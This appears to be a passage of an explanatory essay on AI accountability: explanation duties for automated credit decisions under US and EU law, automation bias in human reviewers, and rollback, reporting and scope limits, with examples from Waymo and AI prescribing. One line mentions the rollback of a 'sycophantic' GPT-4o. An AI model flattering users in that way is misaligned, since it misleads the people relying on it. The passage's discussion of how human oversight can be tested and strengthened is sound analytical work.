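In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. But if the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one.

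European law can require more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

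The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for AI in sensitive uses, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they receive | Does it require an account of the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | A refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | No |
| EU data protection law, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | A person affected by an automated decision | The procedure and principles applied to their data | In part, in plain language |
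| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Instructions, including accuracy and known risks | Only as far as the user needs to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Enough understanding to monitor, override or stop it | Only its relevant abilities and limits |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by certain decisions | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |

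These articles of the AI Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. Under the agreed timetable, Articles 13 and 14 apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The data protection rules behind the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling already apply.

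The right in that ruling covers decisions made solely by automated means. A bank could try to avoid it by having an employee sign off on each refusal, though this shouldn't count if the employee has no real influence over the result. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, so the employee's signature wouldn't avoid it.

Even a short list of factors can be hard to provide, because it has to be true. If a lender uses a simple scorecard, an employee can see which answers lowered the applicant's score. With an opaque model, the lender can change one item and run the application again. Suppose the model rejects an applicant who earns €1,800 a month and owes €5,000. If it still rejects the application with an income of €2,000 but accepts it with no debt, the lender has good evidence that the debt mattered. The test doesn't show how the model works internally,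 but it may satisfy the Court of Justice.

A language model's random errors make this harder. If the model refuses an application in six runs out of ten, and the same application without the debt in one out of ten, the debt clearly affects the decision, but so does chance. Regulation B's sample reasons for denying credit don't include chance. The lender could reduce the problem by using a model that gives the same answer every time, or by running the application several times before deciding.

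### Reviewers who agree too easily

Many of these safeguards rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Article 14 warns of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Earlier experiments found this bias in members of the public reading chatbot answers, but professionals can be just as vulnerable.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

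| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group classified fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment may exaggerate the problem in hospitals, because wrong suggestions were unusually common and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But a busy radiologist who sees an error only once in several hundred scans has less reason to stay alert.

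Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. On average, access to the predictions didn't improve their diagnoses. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore make them reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

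Officials also often leave a system's decision alone. From 2014, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which affected the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The program may have been right in the cases they left alone, but staff also reported having little time to consider each case, so the low figure is weak evidence that they agreed with it.

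If Nolla's doctors in Utah see the AI's prescription before they form an opinion, the 95% agreement may partly measure their willingness to go along with it. "Independently" may mean only that the two doctors don't consult each other. If each doctor misses 10% of bad prescriptions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But if the same plausible recommendation misleads them both, they could both miss nearly 10%, and the second doctor would add very little.

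In a stronger test, doctors would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, at least for a sample of patients. The company could also slip known errors into the review queue and count how many the doctors catch. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images.

The Austin incident shows a different weakness in human review. The car had stopped and asked for help, so the remote assistant wasn't deferring to it, and one wrong answer was enough to start it moving again. In Nolla's first stage, by contrast, both doctors have to approve a prescription, so either can stop a mistake. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants.

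### Rolling back, reporting and staying small

Waymo could perhaps have restored its previous software, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. This would probably have stopped the waiting cars from moving off, since they began doing so only after the new release. But it would also have removed any safety improvements in that release, so it wasn't obviously the better choice. Waymo instead wrote a new fix and kept the cars on the road. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update. Rollback can only prevent future harm. It can't undo a crash, and it helps people who were already refused a loan only if the bank finds them and reconsiders their applications.

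A developer also has to learn of a failure before it can fix it. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* notes that an Atlanta television station broadcast one of the first videos. In Austin, school buses had cameras that recorded vehicles passing their stop arms, and the school district documented 19 violations. Few other AI systems have their failures recorded this well. In the acne pilot, a patient will notice a rash, and stage 3 sends every reported side effect to a doctor, but a mistake that leads to no complaint has only a 10% chance of being in the monthly sample. An applicant wrongly refused credit usually can't tell that anything went wrong, and a bank doesn't learn whether somebody it refused would have repaid.

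Limiting what a system may do works even if nobody notices the failure. If Nolla's AI can't prescribe pills, it can't prescribe a dangerous one by mistake. In November 2025 Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children. That would have prevented the violations in those hours whatever their cause, but Waymo refused. Agreeing would have hurt Waymo and people who wanted a taxi at those times, some of whom might have travelled with a more dangerous human driver instead.

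Companies also have good reasons to widen the limits once a system seems to work. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Doctronic wants to add drugs to its list, possibly including diabetes injections. A clean record on acne cream would be weak evidence that these expansions would be safe, because the new drugs can do more harm and the new patients may differ. If regulators let companies expand, the cautious course is to return each time to the first stage, in which a doctor approves every prescription.
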